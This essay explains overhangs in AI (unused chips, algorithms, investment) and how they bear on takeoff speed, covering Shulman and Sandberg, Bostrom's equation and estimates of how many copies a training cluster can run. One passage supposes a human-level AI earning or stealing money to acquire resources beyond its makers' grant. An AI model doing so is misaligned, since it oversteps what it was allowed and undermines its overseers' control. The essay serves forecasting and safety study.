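# Hardware and software overhangs and the speed of AI takeoff

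## What is an overhang, and what is takeoff speed?

In AI, an overhang is a stock of unused potential that developers could quickly turn into more AI, or more capable AI. Suppose a company finishes a model that needs 1,000 computer chips to run, and the world already has 1,000,000 suitable chips. If the company can rent or buy them all, it could soon be running a thousand copies of the model. If the world had only 1,000 such chips, the company could run just one copy until factories made more. Existing chips are one kind of overhang. Other kinds include money that a company could spend on a bigger model but has not yet spent, and better algorithms that nobody has found yet.

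These stocks matter most if AI systems take over the work of AI research. A thousand artificial researchers who start work in the same month might improve AI very fast if many easy improvements remain, but they would achieve much less if human researchers had already found those improvements. Writers on the subject use *takeoff* to mean the period of rapid change that could follow, and they disagree about how fast it would go.

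### Training, running and effective compute

A developer uses chips first to train a model and then to run it. During *training*, the chips adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit a body of data or score well on set tasks. During *inference*, the chips run the finished model to answer a question or write a program. In AI, "compute" means both computation and the hardware that supplies it. People count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Because the totals are huge, they compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP is two OOMs larger than a run of 10^26.

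A count of FLOP doesn't measure the quality of the algorithms. Outside machine learning, for example, programs called SAT solvers, which solve a type of logic puzzle, have improved greatly. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, their improvement since the early 2000s is equivalent to cutting the required computation by as much as 100 to 1,000 times. Researchers account for such gains by using *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early paper to use the concept, and it combined better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms in a single graph.

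Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wrote the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The last two factors multiply to give physical FLOP. The first is a ratio to some base year. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms, to take Davidson's illustration, software efficiency in 2025 is ten. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

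log(effective compute) = log(software efficiency) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(dollars spent)

A tenfold gain in any of the three factors therefore adds one order of magnitude (OOM), and a developer can reach the same total with different combinations of gains.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give rough estimates of these factors in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in AI hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. In OOMs, that is 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48, or a little over one OOM a year. They reasonably call this conservative, since they also cite an estimate of 6-fold a year for algorithms, which would raise the total to about 1.35 OOMs.

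Growth rates add in the same way, so a first estimate of takeoff time is the distance in OOMs divided by the speed in OOMs per year. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* works through an invented case in which a weaker AI needs 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a human-level one needs 10^36. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. These rates compound continuously, so they sum to 110%, which is about a threefold rise, or half an OOM, each year. Six OOMs then take about 13 years. At the pace Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same distance would take six years.

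*GATE* acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification. It treats every new algorithm as if it only reduced the computation needed to match an older algorithm's result, and it leaves out training data. The three factors are also not fully independent. Some algorithmic improvements only help at large scale, so a laboratory that cannot afford large runs may never find them. Effective compute is still the best common unit available for comparing kinds of overhang, and most of the models of takeoff use it.

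### The dispute over the word

"Overhang" has meant several things. The older use concerned hardware for *running* AI. In a 2010 talk, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used "hardware overhang" for the case in which chips keep improving while the software for human-level AI is still missing, according to Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defined the phrase in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The world with a million chips is an overhang in this sense. The entry also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and, for a while, scarce.

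Other definitions focus on algorithms. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate took place, applies the term to situations where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

By early 2023, usage had drifted so far that Zach Stein-Perlman advised people to drop the term or define it every time. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, he reported that friends had given him different definitions. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought that concept was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, one could train human-level AI on very little hardware. The claim that enough hardware exists is therefore vague unless one specifies the algorithms. He proposed an official meaning in case the field wanted one, which was that an overhang exists to the extent that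 developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Later that year, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, he used a similar definition and suggested measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same world. Suppose again that there are a million suitable chips, and that a company trains its model on 900,000 of them and can run the finished model on 1,000. By the AI Impacts definition the overhang is very large, because a thousand copies can start at once. By Stein-Perlman's it is almost zero, because the next training run can use only a ninth more chips than the last. In practice, too, training a model takes far more chips than running it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about 8 to run. A reply on the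 AI Impacts blog said that people had become less likely to use "overhang" in the sense that depends on a model needing little compute to run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) returned to that sense as the original one.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post proposed splitting the term in two, with the arrival of AGI as the dividing line. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. A *pre-AGI overhang* exists to the extent that researchers could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs have grown as large as developers could quickly make them. Current algorithms might already be good enough and need only scaling, or they might lack one or two insights that are within reach. A *post-AGI overhang* is the difference in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design, discovered with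 AI's help, that uses the same amount of training compute. The split is an improvement because much of the first overhang is unspent money and unused chips, while the second consists entirely of better software. But each half still mixes or hides things that would be useful to measure separately.

### Four kinds of overhang

It is clearer to name each overhang after what remains unused. Three of the four kinds below correspond to the three factors of effective compute, and the fourth is a stock of physical machines.

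| Kind | What remains unused | What using it up does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Chips that already exist and could quickly turn to AI, beyond what the first capable system needs | Runs more copies, or supplies a larger training run |
| Software overhang | Better algorithms that are possible on existing hardware but not yet found or used | Raises software efficiency |
| Investment overhang | Room to raise spending on the largest training run | Raises dollars spent |
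| Hardware-efficiency overhang | Improvements in chips that engineers could still make | Raises FLOP per dollar |

Hardware and investment overhangs are closely connected, since a company in a hurry can buy only chips that already exist. Davidson made this point in a comment on one of the takeoff models, saying that the room for more spending depends on what fraction of the world's AI chips the largest training run already uses. The software overhang has other names. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, treats it as the distance to "effective limits" on software. A *software intelligence explosion* is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

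"Hardware overhang" can mean two different things. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post with a small mathematical model, uses the phrase for gains in FLOP per dollar that engineers have not yet attained. The table calls this the hardware-efficiency overhang. Unlike a stock of existing chips, it cannot be used to run copies of an AI system until someone designs and builds the better chips. The two can even move in opposite directions. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, describes the worry that chips would keep improving during a five-year ban on AI progress, so that developers could train far larger systems as soon as it ended. During such a ban, engineers would use up the hardware-efficiency overhang while the stock of good chips grew, so whether the ban raised or lowered the "hardware overhang" would depend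 on which meaning was intended.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them. This gap concerns the adoption of existing AI and has little to do with how fast new abilities arrive.

### Two measures of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating cognitive work to far exceeding human ability. Authors place its start and end differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts well before human level, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops at 100%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human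 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the group expects this to take 1.5 years if laboratories go at full speed. The later part of takeoff, when AI does most AI research and progress is much faster than before, is called the *explosive takeoff*.

All of these milestones concern what AI can do. Its effect on the world can come sooner or later, so Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates capability takeoff from impact takeoff. For example, regulation might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff by its economic impact: world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Overhangs most directly affect capability, which is also easier to model than impact.

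Even for capability, "fast" can mean either that few years separate the two milestones or that effective compute rises by many OOMs per year at the peak. For example, two takeoffs might each cover six OOMs in three years, one by gaining two OOMs every year and the other by gaining one, then one, then four. They last equally long, but the second has twice the peak speed.

The best measure of takeoff speed depends on the risk being considered. The number of years between milestones determines how long governments have to react to early warnings, and how long researchers can study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Peak speed matters more for the plan of using trustworthy AI systems to supervise slightly more capable ones, because the supervisors may fall behind when progress is fastest. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* measures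 takeoff by its peak speed for roughly this reason.

The same post describes how a larger overhang can raise the peak rate of progress without shortening the takeoff. It treats each overhang as a pool that drains at a *consumption rate*, the share of what remains that developers use up per year. If the rate is one half, a software overhang of four OOMs yields two OOMs in the first year, one in the second, a half in the third and a quarter in the fourth. An overhang of eight OOMs yields four, then two, then one, then a half. Progress in the first and fastest year doubles, but after four years both pools have drained by the same fraction, fifteen-sixteenths. Under the post's definition, takeoff ends when the pool is nearly empty, so both takeoffs last equally long.

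That result depends on the choice of end point. If takeoff instead ends at a fixed level of ability, three OOMs above the start, the smaller pool takes two years to supply those three OOMs and the larger one takes about eight months. The bigger overhang then makes takeoff faster by both measures.

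## Why might hardware run ahead of software?

Computer chips have improved for decades without anyone building a human-level AI. If that continues, a hardware overhang will form. In a 2010 talk, Shulman and Sandberg argued that, in this case, the later human-level AI arrives, the more suddenly its effects would follow.

### The hardware argument

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast made by several AI researchers and writers, including Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The first premise is that within several decades, steady exponential improvement in hardware will make it cheap to buy more processing power than a human brain has. The second is that programmers will then probably need no more than two decades to write software with broadly human-level abilities, and then superhuman ones. On these premises, human-level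 AI should arrive before 2060.

Sandberg's own account of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives looser dates, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040 and human-level AI within 30 years after that. It also adds a step in which human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Sandberg found this step moderately plausible because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. He was more confident about the hardware. Under the relevant version of Moore's law, computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months, and the semiconductor industry's plans at the time were very optimistic.

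Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers had usually disputed the inference that cheap hardware would lead to human-level software. A very fast computer is little help to someone who doesn't know what program to write. Shulman and Sandberg could leave that dispute open because they were asking what each side should expect if it is right.

### Early and soft, or late and sharp

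Suppose researchers know roughly how to build a human-level AI and lack only the computing power. They will succeed as soon as some project can afford enough of it, so the first system will need nearly as much computing power as anyone can pay for. Sandberg pictured a project running on the future counterpart of Google's servers or of the American supercomputer Sequoia. Such a project will have little computing power left for a second copy. The number of copies can grow only as fast as the stock of hardware, so the intelligence explosion will start at about the pace of Moore's law.

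If software is the limit, hardware passes the level that a human-level AI needs and keeps getting cheaper while researchers still lack some essential idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the program, a few copies very fast, or a bigger version. This is a hardware overhang, and it makes a fast and abrupt intelligence explosion possible.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, so it grows about a hundredfold in ten years and ten-thousandfold in twenty. Suppose also that a well-funded project can first afford the hardware to run one human-level AI in 2040. If the software is ready by then, the project can run one copy in 2040, about 100 in 2050 and 10,000 in 2060, all on the same budget. If the software isn't ready until 2060, the project goes from running no copies to running 10,000 on the first day.

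Both worlds have 10,000 copies in 2060. The delay has added no computing power, and the early world is probably ahead because its AI workers have had twenty years to improve chips and programs. But people in the late world get all 10,000 copies at once, without having watched the number grow from one as people in the early world did.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early explosion that begins gradually, and pessimists a late one that is very sharp. He thought it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. That goes a little too far, because AI could come late and still be short of hardware if chips stop improving before human-level computing power becomes cheap. An early and sharp explosion is also possible, if the hardware is already good enough and somebody has the missing idea next year. The sharpness depends on the gap between when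 the hardware is sufficient and when the software is ready. A late date for AI suggests a long gap only if we are confident that hardware will keep improving.

The sharp case worried Sandberg because it would follow a long run of disappointing results, when few people would see any reason to prepare. There would be little time to make the AI docile, and the large advantage of moving first would tempt developers to cut corners on safety. One remedy he considered was to slow Moore's law deliberately, but he doubted that anyone would want to. Another was to speed up brain emulation (scanning a brain and running it as software), in the hope that the first human-level system would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But he conceded that emulation could be delayed by unsolved problems in neuroscience while chips improved, which would create another hardware overhang.

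### How much had hardware improved AI?

In the 2010 talk, Shulman and Sandberg reviewed the evidence that better hardware makes AI perform better, and in many fields they found a real but weak link. Faster machines had brought some remarkable gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms by automated search. The growth of computing had helped indirectly by drawing more clever people into computer science. Even so, better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps than better hardware did.

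Their broadest comparison covered the four decades from 1970. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI's intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, which are steps that must happen one after another. Researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Important ideas are rare, and hiring more people does not bring them proportionally sooner. As he put it, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten, although the total labor is equal.

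The comparison is suggestive at best. No known scale of intelligence implies that a billionfold rise in hardware should produce a billionfold rise in intelligence. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds one fixed step of ability, a billionfold increase adds only nine steps, which could look like stagnation if the steps are small. The figure also describes hardware in general, so it is weak evidence of how much computing power AI researchers actually put into their programs.

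Later experience has gone against the view that hardware matters only weakly. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* attributes most of the improvement in AI to better software, including training techniques and model designs, and to growth in computing power for training, which came from better chips and heavy investment in larger clusters of them. Developers could make use of the extra computing power because they had abundant data for training larger systems. The 2010 evidence may have been fair for its time, when few programs could make good use of a machine a thousand times bigger, but it was a poor guide to what would happen once such programs existed.

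### What could more copies do?

Anna Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave two reasons why spare hardware would matter so much. People can make an AI program think faster by moving it to any faster machine that is available, whereas biological minds run at a fixed rate. They can also copy the program onto a second computer instead of spending decades raising and educating another human expert. Salamon also reported that most AI researchers of the day suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, the hardware to run AI at far more than human speed might already exist by the time somebody wrote the program.

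*Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls this situation a "computing overhang". In its scenario, people or the AIs themselves could copy AIs across all the available hardware. AIs would quickly outnumber humans, and each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. That requires a very large overhang. Going from one affordable copy to eight billion takes about 33 doublings of computing power, or roughly 50 years of Moore's law on a fixed budget. If the copies could also spread to other computers with a thousand times the project's own capacity, it would still take about 34 years. A much shorter delay could allow enough copies to transform a single field, such as AI research, but an AI population larger than humanity requires either decades of delay or a program that needs extraordinarily little computing power.

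The evidence that Shulman and Sandberg gave for expecting a sharp takeoff is also in tension with it. They thought software progress was slow because extra researchers add little when the work has to be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 artificial researchers who start on the same day would run into the same problem. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies, since it shortens each step, but experiments would still take time. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, similarly argued that faster minds don't mean much faster progress, because slower processes soon become the bottleneck. The overhang guarantees a sudden increase in the amount of work that AI can do, but whether AI itself also improves suddenly depends on how well research can be divided among many workers.

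### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom put hardware overhang into a more general account of takeoff in *Superintelligence*. The superintelligence that ends his takeoff is a machine that vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate one more likely than a slow one, and argued for this with a simple formula:

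rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response to a given amount of effort. A takeoff can be fast because optimization power is high, recalcitrance is low, or both. Bostrom said that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms, so it is more useful for sorting arguments than for making predictions.

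A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, the denominator in Bostrom's equation for the rate at which a system's intelligence grows. While spare computers are available, a project can raise its system's total ability by buying more of them, without any new ideas. In the short run, twice the money buys twice the computers, which run twice as many copies. Bostrom noted that a system that first runs on a personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars, whereas one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. Later, as digital minds occupy more of the world's computers, buyers bid up the price and recalcitrance rises again until manufacturers build new factories. Custom-made chips might provide a one-time gain of another one or two orders of magnitude.

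Bostrom also described a second kind of overhang, which he called *content overhang*. Content is what a system knows, rather than the algorithms it thinks with. He imagined a descendant of TextRunner, a program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. This descendant could understand text only as well as a ten-year-old child, but it could read at a machine's speed. It would know less than an adult but think faster, so overall it would be about as capable as a person. If it then read everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks, it would know far more than any human and become at least weakly superintelligent, without any change to its algorithms. Bostrom also mentioned an algorithm overhang, meaning improvements already designed but not yet applied, though he thought it less likely.

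The numerator grows as well. People put more money and effort into a project that looks promising, and later the system can work on its own improvement. Bostrom called the point at which the system contributes more to this than everyone else combined the *crossover*. He illustrated its importance with a small model. Write I for the system's intelligence, and suppose that outside researchers supply a constant effort c. If the system's ability nevertheless doubles every 18 months, it must be getting easier to improve as it gets better. Recalcitrance is then 1/I, and

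dI/dt = cI

When the system's own effort counts as well, I joins c in the numerator:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

At the crossover I equals c, so total effort is twice what it was at the start. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Within 18 months the system's ability has grown a thousandfold, and soon afterwards the formula goes to infinity, so some physical limit must stop the growth before then. If recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the system itself, the result is ordinary exponential growth. The explosive curve therefore depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. An overhang can justify that assumption only until the spare chips or the unread books run out.

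The overhang's larger effect may be to carry a system to the crossover in one jump. Suppose that 10,000 people work on improving AI and that one copy of the first human-level system does the work of one of them. A project that can run only one copy adds 0.01% to the total effort. If the overhang lets it run 10,000 copies, it matches the whole field on the first day.

*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, broke his argument into ten steps and called the step from rapid improvement at human level to the crossover the most controversial. The post used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast.

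The post also covers whether more effort speeds up a technology. Government funding for renewable energy in the richer countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, yet measures of the technology's progress showed surprisingly little relationship to funding, and some followed nearly straight lines. This is one example, and research money can take many years to have an effect, but it suggests, as Sandberg's bottlenecks do, that doubling the workforce would not double the rate of progress.

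### Would a project have used the cheap resources already?

Bostrom's examples assume that the spare chips and the unread library are still available when AI reaches human level. A participant in the reading group questioned this, since a machine that reads extremely fast would surely have read most of the internet before it got that far. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly replace good software, a project would have bought it long before. Either resource would make a great difference to an AI that suddenly appeared at human level without having used it, but developers have strong reasons to use both earlier.

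A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, later argued that a promising AI project would already be running on about as much hardware as it could get. An overhang would form only if its researchers spent years on modest machines and then scaled up enormously just when the design no longer needed work. The critic also doubted that extra machines would help immediately, because many algorithms run faster on more processors only after someone finds a way to split them into parallel parts.

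The objection has held up very well for content. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of internet text while the models were still far below human level at most tasks, and that training is a large part of why they became capable. In Bostrom's sequence, a system reaches human-level understanding before it reads the library, but what happened was largely the reverse. Some knowledge is not in any library. Another member of the reading group pointed out that expertise comes from practice and setbacks as well as from books, and that a person needs about twenty years of it to become a chief hardware designer. But nobody can absorb that sort of knowledge in a few weeks of reading, so it offers little support for a fast takeoff.

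Defenders of the overhang reply that a resource may be useless until one particular discovery makes it useful. For example, systems below human level may be unable to really read, and the algorithm that can may be so different from its predecessors that adding hardware to the old ones achieves nothing. A project would then have no reason to use the spare resources before the discovery, because any AI it built would be too weak to benefit from them. The first AI built afterward would get the whole benefit at once.

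The commenter who offered this reply also saw that it "simply pushes back the rhetorical buck", because it explains the sudden jump by a sudden discovery that itself needs explaining. This objection is correct about the timing, since spare chips give no reason to expect a decisive insight to come late or all at once. But the overhang still affects the size of the jump. The same discovery yields one expensive system if there is no spare hardware, and thousands if there is a great deal of it. An argument for a sharp takeoff therefore needs both a sudden discovery and spare hardware, and only the spare hardware follows from Moore's law.

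The case for a single late insight is weak. One member of the reading group observed that large projects rarely depend on one final idea, and that someone could tell the same story about any unfinished technology. The critic on the EA Forum thought this idea fit poorly with both the slow, steady progress of AI over 60 years and the complexity of human intelligence.

Another reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal money to get resources that its makers could not. This could matter a great deal for a small group with little money, but it matters much less for a project with a government's budget, which can already buy most of what is for sale.

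A further reply in the same discussion does not depend on an overhang. Suppose a machine already has superhuman speed and knowledge and lacks only good judgment, and its developers have used every cheap resource they could find. When its judgment reaches the human level, the machine as a whole will be well above that level, because it was already ahead in everything else. The passage from subhuman to superhuman could therefore be quite short. But such a machine would probably be very useful, and very visible, for years beforehand.

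This dispute is mostly about how well hardware can substitute for software before AI reaches human level. If it substitutes well, developers will buy and use as much hardware as they can, so no large unused stock will build up. Otherwise, they will leave it unused until the right algorithm appears. In the effective-compute formula, hardware is a good substitute because more of it can make up for worse algorithms.

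### The era of large training runs

AI development today looks much more like the hardware-limited case in the 2010 argument. The leading developers have found that more computing power gives better models, and buy as much as they can afford. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, the first human-level AI should therefore be expensive and the takeoff should begin gradually.

Even a takeoff that began gradually, at the existing pace of progress, would now be quick. In 2010, Sandberg expected a hardware-limited explosion to start at the pace of Moore's law, which would double computing power in 18 months. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, a rate Forethought also estimates, and at that pace it rises roughly thirtyfold in 18 months.

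Sandberg's account also assumes that producing the first AI takes the same amount of computing power as running it. Training takes far more than running, so a project that used all its computing power for training can still have an overhang when training ends.

Chips are also durable, so the "already used up" objection applies less to them than to a library. A model gains little from reading the same book again, but a data center that has spent a year running a weaker model can run a better one the next day. If researchers find a much more efficient algorithm, every chip in the building does more useful work, however busy it was before. The resulting jump comes from the software overhang, and it is larger the more data centers the world has built.

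*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this possibility to challenge the view that developers should advance AI quickly, so that the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's computing power and change stays gradual. It argues that even an AI that needs so much computing power might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chip designs, and that a thousand smarter and much faster AIs could soon follow. To show how much room there is for greater efficiency, it compares a modern data center, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human, who needs about as much as a large light bulb.

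The comparison with the brain makes it plausible that much more efficient AI is physically possible. But it doesn't show how hard the improvements are to find, and a brain is a poor guide to what existing chips can do because it is a very different kind of machine. If Anyone Builds It also appeals to thresholds: the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but very quick by evolutionary ones. If AI passes a similar threshold, even a steady increase in hardware could have sudden results. So if hardware is scarce at the start, a sharp takeoff can't come from suddenly using idle machines, but this leaves open how much more the machines already in use could do with better software.

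## How many copies can run once training ends?

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips used for training can run many copies once training ends.

### The arithmetic

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of a word. To process one token, the chips multiply each of the model's *parameters* (its adjustable internal numbers) by some value and add the result to a running total. This takes two FLOP per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to write a token.

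Training takes about three times as much computation per token. The chips process the token in the same way, for 2N FLOP, and then work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. A cluster that finishes this in T seconds performs 6ND/T FLOP per second, and dividing by the cost of writing a token gives its output afterward:

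tokens per second = (6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

The size of the model does not affect how many copies the training cluster can run, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens per second. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second, which is much faster than people read, the cluster can run roughly 100,000 copies. If the developer had used twice as many chips and finished in 50 days, it could run 200,000.

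The number of copies also grows with the size of the training run, but more slowly. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With 100 times more compute, the best model therefore has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens. If training time stays the same, the number of copies depends only on the number of training tokens, so it also rises tenfold, growing with the square root of training compute. By this rule, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP leaves enough hardware for about 130,000 copies at 50 tokens per second, and a run of 10^28 FLOP leaves enough for 1.3 million. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses this asymmetry between training and inference to explain how spending on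 training affects takeoff.

Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends, because a smaller model takes less computation to run. This raises the number of copies further. If useful training data ran out, developers would have to put extra computation into more parameters. D would then stay the same, and the number of copies would stop growing.

### Memory and idle chips

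The formula assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, but they are usually less efficient at running it. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process many of its tokens at once. A running copy generates tokens one at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one. Many copies can share one fetch, but each needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is handling.

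Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running a model reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, and says that memory speed is typically the bottleneck for long texts. If chips reach 25% of peak in training and 10% when running the trained model, the number of copies falls from 100,000 to about 40,000.

Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, hardly change the basic arithmetic, because N then stands for the parameters in use and still cancels. But all the parameters have to fit in memory, which leaves less room for the copies' own data. Memory limits may be easing. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

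### A million copies?

In April 2024, devrandom estimated that the hardware used to train an AGI could run about a million copies of it at once, if the AGI resembled current language models. The estimate starts from Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. One H100 could write about 2,000 tokens per second with this model. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, that gives

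24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1,200,000 copies

This is about twelve times the figure in the 100-day example, although Meta also used about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is so high mainly because the cluster is very large and training the model needed only a small part of its capacity. Writing the assumed 2,000 tokens per second takes 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 28% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, which is optimistic for long texts but possible for short ones. At that rate of computation, the cluster could do all the training for Llama 3 70B in 11 days.

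According to a footnote in the post, Meta had two such clusters and was still training a model with 400 billion parameters. The larger model takes nearly six times as much compute per token, so one cluster could run only about 210,000 copies of it.

Memory could reduce even the count for the smaller model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 3 70B takes up 140 of them at 16-bit precision. To reach 1.2 million copies, each server would have to run 400, which leaves only 1.25 gigabytes of working memory per copy. If each copy needs 10 gigabytes because it is working through a long document, only 50 fit on a server, and the cluster can run 150,000.

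For 2024 hardware, an estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 copies is easier to defend than a million. By the square-root rule, a million becomes a reasonable estimate for a training run 25 to 100 times larger.

### How many workers is that?

A copy that writes 50 tokens per second may do more or less work than a person. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The cluster in the 100-day example generates 450 billion tokens a day. If each token were worth as much as a token of human thought, the cluster would match almost 1.9 million people.

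But current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a human programmer an hour. At that rate, the cluster does the daily work of only 56,000 to 560,000 people.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI's actual hardware in 2025, counting only the 44% of computing power that OpenAI used to run models. It estimated that this share could run 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Such a wide range is reasonable because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a day of human work.

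Long reasoning also reduces how much training a developer needs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that reasoning techniques let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the computation for *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. By the 2022 scaling rule, the new model would have about a third as many parameters, so the same chips could generate about three times as many tokens. If each task took ten times as many tokens, however, those chips could handle only about a third as many tasks at once. The developer would therefore need less computation for training but more for every task the model performs afterward.

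A similar loss occurs if one AI can't do an expert's job alone. devrandom recognized that AGI might first arrive as a group of weaker models working together, which would raise the hardware cost and so shrink the overhang. If it takes 100 agents to do the work of one expert, 100,000 copies amount to only 1,000 experts. That limit might not last long, because *Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. At that pace, it would fall a hundredfold in less than two years.

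### Copies that run during training

Developers now follow pre-training with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems, its attempts are scored, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The chips have to run the model to produce these attempts, so much of this stage is inference.

During reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to generate each token of an attempt, and about 6N more if it then trains on that token. If the cluster performs both steps equally efficiently, it is therefore running about a quarter of the copies it could run after training. The fraction is higher if developers discard many attempts without training on them. The number of copies therefore rises about fourfold at most when this stage ends, whereas it would go from zero to 100,000 after pre-training alone.

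The copies that run during reinforcement learning spend their time on practice problems, so they don't yet add to the workforce. The developer can watch them improve, so an unnoticed jump in ability is less likely. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

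### Who uses the chips now?

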